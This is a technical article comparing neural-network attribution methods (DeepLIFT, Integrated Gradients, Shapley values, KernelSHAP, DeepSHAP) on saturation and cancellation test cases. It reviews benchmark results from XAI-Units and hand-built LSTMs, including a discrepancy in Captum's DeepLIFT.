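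When all the changes push a unit in the same direction, one of the parts is 0 and RevealCancel gives the same scores as the Rescale rule. On the clipped sum at (2, 0.5), it therefore gives 0.8 and 0.2, although the Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25. RevealCancel averages over the two orders of adding the parts, but within a part it divides credit in proportion to each input's change.

RevealCancel only partly meets the implementation-invariance objection. It gives the same scores, 1.5 and −0.5, for both of the networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used against DeepLIFT. But it still gives different scores for the single-clip and double-clip networks, because every change in them pushes in the same direction.

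| Method | f at (3, 1) | g at (3, 1) | Single-clip at (2, 1) | Double-clip at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Rescale | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| RevealCancel | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

A tester who used only f and g would wrongly conclude that RevealCancel doesn't depend on how the network computes its output.

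RevealCancel can also give credit to noise. Take ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) at (1.5, 1.5), measured from (0, 0). The features cancel and the unit is off at both points, so the Rescale rule gives both features 0. RevealCancel gives them 0.25 and −0.25, because x₁ alone would have turned the unit on. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the Rescale rule when changes too small to turn a unit on are noise. For DNA models, kundajelab's code therefore defaults to Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect short patterns in the sequence, and RevealCancel in the dense layers that combine them.

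Many users don't have this choice. Captum's *DeepLift* supports only the Rescale rule and, according to kundajelab's documentation, so do DeepSHAP and DeepExplain. A published "DeepLIFT" result may therefore come from either rule, and the two give different scores on the clipped difference.

### Explaining the sigmoid's output or its input

DeepLIFT can recover the whole change in a saturated output and still give scores that look wrong when a user compares different inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with σ(x₁ + x₂) and a baseline of (0, 0). At (50, 0), the output is almost 1 and x₁ gets 0.5, the whole rise from the baseline. At (100, 100), x₁ is twice as large but gets only 0.25. (The paper says the output there is close to 0, but it is close to 1.)

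| Input | Output | Scores for the output | Scores for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | about 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| (100, 0) | about 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| (100, 100) | about 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 |

The score for x₁ falls because x₂ now shares the credit, even though the evidence from x₁ has grown. This isn't a fault of the Rescale rule. The output can rise by at most 0.5 from its baseline, and at (100, 100) the features have equal values and equal roles, so any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry, including Integrated Gradients, must give them 0.25 each.

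Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to explain the logit instead, which here is x₁ + x₂. If the output is a probability p, the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so adding 1 to the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the table, the scores for the logit grow with the evidence, and the score for x₁ doesn't depend on x₂.

With the Rescale rule, this choice doesn't affect the ranking of features for a single input, because the sigmoid is the last step and its multiplier scales all the scores equally. At (100, 100) the multiplier is 0.5/200, or 0.0025. But the multiplier varies between inputs, so the choice does affect comparisons between them.

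The scores for the output divide up the rise in probability, while the scores for the logit measure how much each feature changed the log-odds. Going from (5, 5) to (50, 50) multiplies both logit scores by ten but raises the probability by less than 0.00005. An insurer whose price depends on the probability of a claim would care about the rise in probability, but a biologist comparing the evidence for a pattern across many DNA sequences would be better served by the logit.

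A classifier with several classes needs one more adjustment. Its last step is usually a softmax, which turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a feature that contributes 3 to each of three logits has no effect on the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract a feature's average contribution across the classes, so contributions of 3, 3 and 3 become 0, 0 and 0, and contributions of 4, 1 and 1 become 2, −1 and −1.

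Switching to the logit removes the saturation that the test is meant to check. In the sigmoid case at (5, 5), the logit is linear, so gradient times input passes with 5 for each feature. The test therefore has to specify its target. In kundajelab's code, the default target for a sigmoid is the logit, so a correct program returns 5 for each feature and fails a test whose expected value is 0.24998. The sample code in the documentation overrides that default by selecting the last layer, so a user who copies it for a sigmoid classifier gets scores for the output instead.

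## How do Shapley values share credit on a plateau?

Shapley values give credit on a plateau because they measure each feature's effect at several stages between baseline and input, including some before the output stops rising. On the clipped sum at (1, 1), the first feature to switch raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets an average of 0.5.

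For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the others are at the baseline. The second bracket is the effect of switching feature i to its actual value after the features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

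With two features there are only two orders, each with a weight of one half. The table gives the effects of x₁ and x₂ in each order.

| Case | Effects if x₁ switches first | Effects if x₂ switches first | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped sum at (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Clipped sum at (2, 0.5) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
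| Clipped difference at (4, 1) | 1 and 0 | 2 and −1 | 3/2 and −1/2 | 4/3 and −1/3 |
| Sigmoid at (5, 5) | 0.493 and 0.007 | 0.007 and 0.493 | 0.24998 each | 0.24998 each |

For the clipped difference, switching x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the cap keeps it at 1 when x₂ is switched. Switching x₂ first lowers the output to −1, so switching x₁ next raises it by 2. The clipped line has only one feature, so there is only one order, and x gets a score of 1.

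The effects within each order add up to the total change in output, because each step starts where the last one ended. Each order therefore satisfies completeness, and so does the average over orders. Sensitivity(a) also holds, as it does for Integrated Gradients, because features that stay at their baseline get no credit.

### Switching features one at a time or together

At (2, 0.5), the two methods give different attributions because they take different paths from (0, 0) to the input. Integrated Gradients changes both features together along a straight line. x₁ changes four times as fast as x₂, so it gets four times the credit. The Shapley calculation changes one feature completely before changing the other, so when x₂ changes first, it gets its full 0.5 regardless of how slowly it changes along the straight line.

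*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the two routes as the diagonal of a cube and its edges, and shows how one method turns into the other. The construction divides each feature's move into m equal parts and computes Shapley values with each part as a separate feature. At (2, 0.5), two parts per feature give total scores of 0.83 and 0.17, and three parts give 0.78 and 0.22. As the parts get smaller, a path that switches them in random order stays closer to the diagonal, and the total scores approach 0.8 and 0.2.

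Both methods satisfy completeness and symmetry, and both give 0 to unused features. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy these axioms and linearity when features are continuous. (Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.) They then add an axiom that makes scores independent of the units of measurement, and prove that one further axiom decides between the two methods, apart from minor technical conditions:

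- **Proportionality** leaves only Integrated Gradients. If the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be in proportion to the features' values.
- **Demand monotonicity** leaves only Shapley values. If a function never decreases as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients each violate an axiom that the other satisfies, each on one of the five test cases. The clipped sum depends only on x₁ + x₂, so proportionality requires a ratio of 4 to 1 at (2, 0.5), but the Shapley values have a ratio of 3 to 1. On the clipped difference, the Integrated Gradients score for x₁ falls from 1.67 at (2.5, 1) to 1.33 at (4, 1), although the function never decreases as x₁ rises. The Shapley value of x₁ is 1.5 at both points.

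Anyone writing a test that demands exact values in these cases must therefore choose an axiom first, and there is little guidance in the literature. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference subjective in 2017. Sundararajan and Najmi return to the minimum of two features, now at (5, 1), and write that it is "not immediately clear which interpretation is obviously superior". (They print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 there, but their own definition gives 0.5 each.) For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at the same point, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. They find the Integrated Gradients values "a bit more principled" because they are proportional to the inputs.

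People's judgments support Shapley values in one related case. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of attribution methods based on Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who together earned $1 for each question their best scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5. The second man is on a plateau, because one more correct answer from him wouldn't change the total. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, while Integrated Gradients gives all $5 to the first man, who leads along the whole line. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with DeepLIFT or LIME, which fits a simple model near the input. The study didn't compare Shapley values with Integrated Gradients. It also measured what people consider a fair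 division of money, which may not be what they want from an explanation of a model.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected to Shapley values for deep networks because they take too much computation and require running the network on mixtures of the input and the baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a single ordering of the pixels takes 10,000 calls to the network, far more than Integrated Gradients usually needs. On the clipped difference, the score of −1/2 for x₂ depends entirely on the output at (0, 1), which is not on the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows to (4, 1). If x₂ never exceeded x₁ in the training data, the network's output at that point would be an extrapolation. Integrated Gradients also uses artificial inputs, but with a black baseline they are darker copies of the picture instead of pictures with some pixels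 blacked out. Shapley values don't need gradients, however, so they also work for models such as decision trees.

### Cancellation looks similar but isn't saturation

The function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) produces a larger disagreement. From a baseline of (0, 0), switching x₁ first raises the output to 1, and switching x₂ then lowers it back to 0. In the other order, neither switch changes the output. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the output stays at 0 and a typical implementation of Integrated Gradients returns 0 for both.

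As with the minimum function earlier, the line runs along the ReLU's corner, so a program that used a slope of 1 there would return 1 and −1 instead. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this ambiguity by using ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). The ReLU's input is negative everywhere on the line except at the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives zero for both inputs. The Shapley values are 0.45 and −0.45.

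The two zero attributions satisfy completeness because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input. This differs from a failed saturation test such as the clipped sum, where the output rises and zeros would leave out that rise. Here the features' effects are hidden because x₂ cancels x₁ before the sum reaches the ReLU. The same cancellation occurs in the linear model x₁ − x₂, which has no flat region. Integrated Gradients shows the opposing effects in the linear model but not inside the ReLU, because the unit stays off along the whole path.

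Whether the zeros are a fault depends on what the user wants to know. Dejl and colleagues describe a network that estimates the risk of a heart attack, where x₁ is chest pain and x₂ is pain that gets worse with breathing. A doctor would want to see that the second symptom cancelled out the first, but two zeros would make both look irrelevant. By their definition, even the Shapley values understate this conflict, because removing x₂ would raise the output by 0.9 and x₁ gets only half of that. They report that, on average, 49% of the neurons in their multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers) had conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. That figure counts neurons, so it doesn't measure how much the conflicts affect the final outputs. A tester who wants to cover cancellation needs a separate test for it, because a method can pass every saturation test and still return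 these zeros.

### Estimating the values by sampling orders

The Shapley values so far are exact, and computing them requires the model's output for every subset of features. Two features have 4 subsets and 20 features have more than a million, so programs for larger models estimate the values. A saturation test of such a program checks the estimate as well as the definition of Shapley values.

The simplest estimate draws some orders at random and averages each feature's effect over them. It is correct on average, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. The error from a single order depends on the function. Where the clipped sum is still rising, as at (0.25, 0.25), each feature has the same effect in both orders, so a single order gives the exact answer. At (1, 1), each feature gets either all the credit or none, depending on the order, so the standard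 deviation for one order is 0.5, the largest possible for effects between 0 and 1.

With 100 orders, the standard deviation at (1, 1) falls to 0.05. A correct program would then miss a tolerance of 0.05 in about 27% of runs, compared with about 4% with 400 orders. Checking the sum doesn't reveal this error because each order's credits add up to the correct total, so if x₁ gets 0.6 by chance, x₂ gets 0.4.

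The problem grows with the number of features that can replace each other. Suppose a model sums 100 features, all equal to 1, and clips the result at 1. In each order, the first feature gets 1 and the other 99 get 0, so each feature's exact score is 0.01. After 100 random orders, which need about 10,000 model calls, any given feature has a 37% chance of never coming first. Its estimated score is then 0, the same wrong answer the gradient gives.

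A common improvement is to follow each sampled order with its reverse. At (1, 1), one such pair contains both possible orders, so the result is exact. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that a single pair is enough for any number of features if no interaction involves more than two of them. A plateau with three interchangeable features doesn't meet that condition. For min(1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃) at (1, 1, 1), the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and its reverse give scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, while the exact values are 1/3 each. x₂ scores 0 because it comes first in neither order. A two-feature test can't detect this error, so a test of a paired estimator needs at least three features.

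### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the scores at once by regression. It switches on various subsets of features, records the output for each, and looks for scores that predict those outputs by simple addition. The scores of the features in a subset should add up to the rise in output that the subset causes. A subset of s features out of n has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

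where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so the regression has to match those two outputs exactly, which makes the scores complete.

For the clipped sum at (2, 0.5), the calculation has four steps:

1. Switching on x₁ alone gives an output of 1, and x₂ alone gives 0.5. Both subsets have a weight of 0.5.
2. The scores must add up to 1, so the score for x₂ is 1 − φ₁.
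3. The squared errors are (1 − φ₁)² for the first subset and (0.5 − (1 − φ₁))² = (φ₁ − 0.5)² for the second.
4. Their sum is smallest halfway between 1 and 0.5, so φ₁ = 0.75 and φ₂ = 0.25.

Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression gives the exact Shapley values if it uses every subset, but it can be far off if it uses only some of them. Suppose the program samples two subsets of the three-feature clipped sum at (1, 1, 1), x₁ alone and x₂ alone. Each gives an output of 1, so the regression sets φ₁ and φ₂ to 1. The scores have to add up to 1, so φ₃ becomes −1. The regression fits both samples exactly, but it gives a negative score to a feature that can never lower the output. Sampling orders can't produce this result, because no order gives a feature less than 0 here.

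Adding the complement of each sampled subset helps. In this example, the complements are x₂ with x₃, and x₁ with x₃. The regression on all four subsets gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is still wrong but no longer negative. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, explain why pairing works so well. They prove that KernelSHAP with paired subsets returns exactly the scores it would get by fitting a richer formula that also has a term for each pair of features. On the inputs that the regression uses, where each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is on and 0 if it is off, the three-feature clipped sum equals

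z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ − z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃

The last term involves three features, so pairing can't capture it. A plateau with n interchangeable features needs terms for groups of every size up to n. PolySHAP lets the user add terms for larger groups, but fitting each extra term takes more samples.

Other recent work concerns which subsets to sample and how many. LeverageSHAP samples every subset size with equal probability, whereas KernelSHAP favours very small and very large subsets. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that a sample count proportional to n log⁴ n is enough for KernelSHAP under certain conditions, and n log² n for LeverageSHAP. *Adalina* (2026) studies unbiased versions of the two sampling schemes and finds that both need at most on the order of n log n samples to reach a given error. These are upper limits,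 so they don't show which method is more accurate on a particular function. A small saturation test doesn't need sampling, because a program can use every subset, and any remaining error is a bug.

Mayer and Wüthrich show that a sample of subsets can also leave the regression without a unique solution. If the program had drawn only the subset {x₁} in the three-feature example, φ₂ and φ₃ could be any two numbers that add up to 0. They also derive a formula for KernelSHAP's sampling error. The formula matched simulations on a four-feature example with as few as 256 samples. A tester could use such a formula to set the tolerance so that a correct program rarely fails.

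### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP avoids sampling subsets by using DeepLIFT's backward pass. In its common form, it computes DeepLIFT scores against each of several baselines and averages them. Lundberg and Lee originally described it as computing Shapley values for each small component of the network and combining them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. The method is fast, but its output generally isn't the Shapley value of the whole network.

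With a single baseline and the Rescale rule, DeepSHAP is the same as DeepLIFT, so it gives 0.8 and 0.2 on the clipped sum at (2, 0.5). Sarpong and Commey state that DeepSHAP is exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline. This is wrong, because the clipped sum network has only such layers and its Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25.

Like DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP lacks implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and Najmi show with the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1). If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, DeepSHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In both cases, each input's Shapley value is 1/3.

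The same thing happens on a plateau. Suppose a network computes min(1, min(1, x₁ + x₂) + x₃), which equals the three-feature clipped sum for non-negative inputs. At (1, 1, 1), the inner and outer clips each turn a rise of 2 into a rise of 1, so each has a multiplier of 1/2. The first two features get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2, although all three play the same role in the function. These scores are complete and positive, so only a symmetry check would reveal the error.

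### One baseline or a background sample

Many programs that compute Shapley values compare the input with each example in a background sample, usually drawn from the training data, and average the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest this when no single baseline is compelling.

As with averaged baselines for Integrated Gradients, background inputs on the plateau lower the correct scores. Suppose the background for the clipped sum at (1, 1) consists of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The output is already 1 at the last three, so they give both features a score of 0. Only (0, 0) gives each feature 0.5, so the average score is 0.125 per feature. A test that expects 0.5 would wrongly fail a correct program. The expected total is 1 minus the background's average output of 0.75, or 0.25. The tester has to calculate this total from the background the program uses. If the program draws 10 baselines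 at random from these four points, it has about a 6% chance of never drawing (0, 0) and so returning 0 for both features.

Replacing the background with its average input takes less computation, but it can give a different answer for a saturated model because the model isn't linear. On the clipped line at x = 2, a background of 0 and 3 gives scores of 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The average input is 1.5, which is on the plateau, so using it as the baseline gives a score of 0. According to Lundberg and Lee, averaging over the background assumes that the features are independent, and using the average input also assumes that the model is linear.

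Users may make this substitution without noticing. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes an all-zero baseline as standard practice and notes that it equals the average input when the features are standardised (shifted and scaled to have an average of 0). A zero baseline therefore doesn't guarantee a low output.

Another version of SHAP replaces absent features with values that are likely given the features that are present. In the form Sundararajan and Najmi analyse, v(S) is the model's average output over the training examples that match the input on every feature in S. This version can create a plateau that the model doesn't have. Suppose each of the input's feature values occurs nowhere else in the training data. Matching on any one feature then leaves only the input, so the first feature in every order gets the whole change and the rest get nothing. Averaging over the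 orders gives all the features equal scores, even in a linear model with very different coefficients. In a linear model of diabetes progression, Sundararajan and Najmi found that this version gave non-zero scores to features with coefficients of zero, while Shapley values with a fixed baseline correctly gave them 0.

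## How have the methods scored on published tests?

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, but not gradient times input, got perfect scores on the logical operations AND and OR, the two functions in Lee and colleagues' XAI-Units benchmark that most resemble the clipped sum. Two other studies test saturation more directly. One uses recurrent networks with adjustable saturation, and the other uses pairs of image patches in which either patch alone produces the full output.

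### AND and OR in XAI-Units

Lee and colleagues ran Captum's versions of the methods on 1,000 test points for each function, and repeated the experiment five times with new random models. Each function takes ten features. The handcrafted networks have weights that make their output match the function exactly. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on 2,600 examples.

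With true as 1 and false as −1, the answer key for OR assigns 2/k to each of the k true inputs and 0 to each false input. The key for AND works the same way with true and false swapped. The table shows the mean squared error against the key, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | AND, handcrafted | OR, handcrafted | AND, trained | OR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
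| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Shapley values, sampled orders | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| Gradient times input | 0.094 | 3.287 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.355 | 0.352 | 0.187 | 0.180 |
| Zero for every feature (calculated) | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

The last row gives the error of a program that always returns 0, assuming all 1,024 combinations of ten true or false inputs are equally common. It isn't from the benchmark. The assumption is roughly right, because a sample this large contains every combination, plus duplicates, according to *datagenerator.boolean*, XAI-Units' documentation of the Boolean data.

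KernelSHAP's error on the handcrafted networks is nearly four times that of a program that returns only zeros. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods which fit a linear model do worse when the network is far from linear. That can't be the whole explanation for KernelSHAP, because its regression gives exact Shapley values when it uses every subset, however nonlinear the model is. The exact Shapley values match the answer key here by symmetry, so the error must come from using too few subsets or from some other setting.

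The 0.010 error for sampled orders also looks like estimation error. In each order, the first true input to OR gets the full credit of 2 and the others get 0. Averaging about 30 random orders would leave a mean squared error of 0.010. The paper doesn't include the number of orders or subsets the programs used.

The results also show that the sign problem in the printed answer key, described earlier, didn't affect the software. AND is false for all but one of the 1,024 combinations, so with the printed key Integrated Gradients would have had an error of about 0.37 instead of 0.

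### Why the trained networks gave different results

On the trained networks, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and sampled Shapley values all had errors of about 0.045 on AND and 0.034 on OR. The standard deviations across trials were also nearly the same, from 0.024 to 0.035. Because the three methods work so differently, these matching errors are more likely to come from the networks than from the methods.

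One possible cause is the baseline. Whenever OR is true, the baseline is the input with all ten features false, the only combination that makes OR false. A network that always answered "true" would be wrong only on that combination, with a mean squared error of about 0.004. The trained OR networks had an average error of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so some of them may have always answered "true".

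If so, the output of those networks never changed from the baseline, and zero was the correct score for every feature. Measured against the answer key, those zeros would still have had an error of 0.092. An unchanged output would also explain why KernelSHAP did better on the trained networks, since there would have been no change for it to divide incorrectly among the features.

### The strange score of gradient times input on OR

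Saturation can't explain the error of 3.287 for gradient times input on OR. Saturation makes gradients vanish, and if every gradient were zero, the error would be 0.092. An error of 3.287 requires scores with a typical size of at least 1.5, and since the inputs are all 1 or −1, the gradients must be that large too.

A slope of 2 for every input fits the reported figure of 3.287 ± 0.005 well. If five inputs are true, the key gives each of them 0.4, while gradient times input would give 2 to each true input and −2 to each false one. The squared error would be 2.56 for each true input and 4 for each false one, with a mean of 3.28. Over all 1,024 combinations, the mean is 3.29.

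The large error seems to be specific to the handcrafted OR network. Flipping all the inputs and the output turns OR into AND, and the other methods have almost the same error on both functions. Gradient times input has an error of 0.066 on both once the networks are trained.

The way the networks are built may explain the difference. According to *model*, XAI-Units' documentation of its networks, the AND network computes the minimum of its inputs and the OR network computes the maximum. The maximum isn't flat at (1, 1), since raising either input raises it. The point is a corner, where the derivative doesn't exist. At least two inputs tie for the maximum in all but ten of the 1,024 combinations, and in those ties the reported slope depends on how the program handles them.

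The same is true of the minimum. With ten inputs, different conventions for ties would give gradient times input these errors on AND:

| Slope returned at a tie | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 for every tied input | 0.089 |
| 1 for one of the tied inputs | 0.100 |
| 1 divided equally among the tied inputs | 0.023 |

The reported error of 0.094 ± 0.002 lies between 0.089 and 0.100 and matches neither, so the convention remains unclear. Either way, the minimum has no plateau at these points, so the error doesn't measure saturation.

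A slope of 2 is harder to explain, because a maximum never has a slope above 1 away from its corners. It could be an artefact of combining several ReLUs at their corners, or the network may compute a maximum only for inputs of 1 and −1.

It is also unclear which network the benchmark used. XAI-Units names a general network for logical formulas as the model for these data, but also lists separate networks for AND and OR. The general network combines inputs two at a time. If it divided the credit equally at each tie, a three-way tie would give one input half the credit and the other two a quarter each. The answer key gives each input a third, so Integrated Gradients would have had an average error of at least 0.002 on OR instead of the reported 0.000.

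The slope of 2 is therefore still a guess, though it fits the figure of 3.287. The arithmetic does show that 3.287 isn't evidence of vanishing gradients, so it shouldn't be cited as a measure of how badly saturation affects gradient times input.

### Tests with cancelling and interacting features

In the Conflicting Features test, zero gradients do affect the scores. The test's model has ten continuous features and ten others that can each cancel one of them. Lee and colleagues report that both features in a conflicting pair get no credit, like the two features that cancelled inside a ReLU in the previous section.

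The next table compares this test with two others from the benchmark. In the interaction test, a categorical feature determines the weight of a continuous one. In the "pertinent negatives" test, the output depends on whether certain features are 0.

| Method | Conflicting, handcrafted | Conflicting, trained | Interacting, handcrafted | Pertinent negatives, handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
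| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Shapley values, sampled orders | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.000 |

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT do no better than gradient times input on the handcrafted conflicts. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule might have done better, but Captum doesn't offer it.

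Sampled Shapley values did best, but even exact Shapley values wouldn't get a perfect score. They average over both orders of removing the features, while the answer key is based on removing the cancelling feature first. With complete cancellation, exact Shapley values would give each feature half the credit it has in the key. Their squared error would be about 0.044, a quarter of the error of a method that returns two zeros. The reported error for sampled Shapley values is a little higher, at 0.055.

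The ranking reverses in the interaction test. Suppose the continuous feature has a weight of 1 when the categorical feature is 0, and a weight of 3 when the categorical feature is 1. If both features equal 1, the output is 3. In the answer key, the continuous feature is credited with all 3 because it is removed first. Gradient times input gives the same answer, because the current slope is 3. The Shapley values are 2 for the continuous feature and 1 for the categorical feature, so they are scored as wrong. A method's rank in these two tests therefore depends partly on the removal order chosen for the benchmark.

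Gradient times input had an error of 11.899 on pertinent negatives, while all the other methods in the table had 0.000. Lee and colleagues suggest that it failed on some models because a gradient describes only local behaviour. Here the feature changes from 0 to 1, and the slope at 1 doesn't show what happens at 0.

On the trained networks, all three methods that use gradients or multipliers had lower errors on conflicting features. Lee and colleagues speculate that training spreads a conflict over several units, so a single switched-off unit doesn't block all the credit. However, the trained networks reproduced the intended function poorly, with a mean squared error of 0.160. The answer key describes the intended function, so it may be partly wrong for these networks.

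### Images and text in XAI-Units

Gradient times input did as well as the other methods on the benchmark's image tests. Each image shows a shape against a textured background, and the benchmark measures the share of the attribution scores, ignoring their signs, that falls on the shape. For a convolutional network trained on every combination of shape and background, this share was 0.955 for gradient times input, 0.949 for Integrated Gradients and 0.944 for DeepLIFT. These results can't show whether the methods recovered the whole change in output, because the share would stay the same if saturation in the last layer shrank every attribution score by the same factor.

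For text, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a rare trigger word. They scored each method by the ratio of the credit it gave the trigger to the positive credit it gave all the other tokens. Integrated Gradients did worst. On the version of the model that responded most reliably, it scored 0.040, compared with 0.669 for sampled Shapley values and 1.000 for removing one token at a time. Lee and colleagues point out that nothing meaningful lies halfway between two words, so integrating along a straight line between them may give inaccurate attributions.

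The test also suits single-token removal, because the trigger word appears only once in the prompt and deleting it changes the response. If the word appeared twice, deleting either copy would leave the other in place, and removal would probably give both no credit, as it does on the clipped sum at (1, 1).

### A discrepancy in Captum's DeepLIFT

XAI-Units also exposed an error in widely used software. One of its classifiers has features that add the same amount to every class's logit, so they don't affect the softmax probabilities and should score 0. The test measures the average squared score that a method gives these features.

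Captum's DeepLIFT scored 62.9 on the handcrafted classifier, with a standard deviation of 80.5 across trials, while every other method scored 0.000. Lee and colleagues traced DeepLIFT's score to the step that subtracts a feature's average contribution across the classes. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend this step for the logits, but Captum applied it to contributions to the softmax output instead.

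| What DeepLIFT explains | Average squared score of irrelevant features |
|---|---|
| Softmax output, Captum's default | 62.9 |
| Logits without the subtraction | 0.991 |
| Logits with the subtraction | 0.000 |

On the trained classifiers, the same software scored 0.002, in line with the other methods, so a tester who used only trained networks would probably have missed the discrepancy. The misplaced subtraction has nothing to do with flat units, but it could make DeepLIFT fail a saturation test that uses this version of Captum to explain a softmax output, even though the Rescale rule handles the plateau correctly.

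### Recurrent networks with adjustable saturation

Hao (2020) varied saturation gradually in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, whereas in XAI-Units it is either present or absent. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and uses sigmoid gates to control its memory cells. Hao chose all the weights by hand, so the correct explanation was known in advance.

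One of the networks reads strings of the letters a to d and checks whether each contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, allowing other letters in between. The network counts letters and completed pairs, and each counter rises by tanh(u), where u is a number Hao chose. A larger u puts the tanh further onto its plateau. The slope of tanh(ux) at x = 1 is 0.42 for u = 1, 0.005 for u = 4 and 0.000004 for u = 8.

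For the string accb, gradient times input gave only zeros at u = 8, while Integrated Gradients still gave non-zero scores at u = 64. The network's output score rose only from 0.761 to 0.762 between u = 4 and u = 8, so the output does not show that the gradient has vanished.

As u rises, the first letter loses its credit sooner than the last. In this string, the a matters only because it opens the gate that lets the network count the pair when b arrives. The weights Hao lists give that gate's sigmoid an input of 4.0 at u = 0.7 and 14.2 at u = 1. At u = 1, the sigmoid's slope is below one millionth, so hardly any gradient reaches the a, but the slope for b is still large. A test that checked only whether some letter had a non-zero score would miss this.

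Inputs that can substitute for each other were a problem in this test too. In the string aacb, either a can form a pair with b, but occlusion and gradient times input gave both a's a score of 0. Hao's explanation is that removing one a leaves the other to pair with b.

### Nearly identical networks with different scores

Hao also found that Integrated Gradients gave visibly different scores at u = 8, 16 and 64, even though tanh(u) differs by less than 0.001 between these networks. Hao concludes that the intuition behind implementation invariance fails in practice, but acknowledges that the networks are technically different functions.

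However, the networks are nearly identical only for whole letters. Integrated Gradients also evaluates them at fractions of a letter, where they differ a great deal. At 5% of the way from the baseline, the counter's step is tanh(0.4) = 0.38 for u = 8 and tanh(3.2) = 0.997 for u = 64. Implementation invariance therefore allows their scores to differ. The difference is still a practical problem, because a user who looks only at real strings can't tell the networks apart.

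A second comparison shows how large the effect can be. Hao built another network that does the same task by simulating a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each letter. This network classifies every string exactly as the counting network does. Hao then took 100 random strings, each containing at least one pair, and repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until no pair remained. The table shows the percentage of the string that had to be deleted, so lower is better.

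| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible order | 42.7 | 42.7 |

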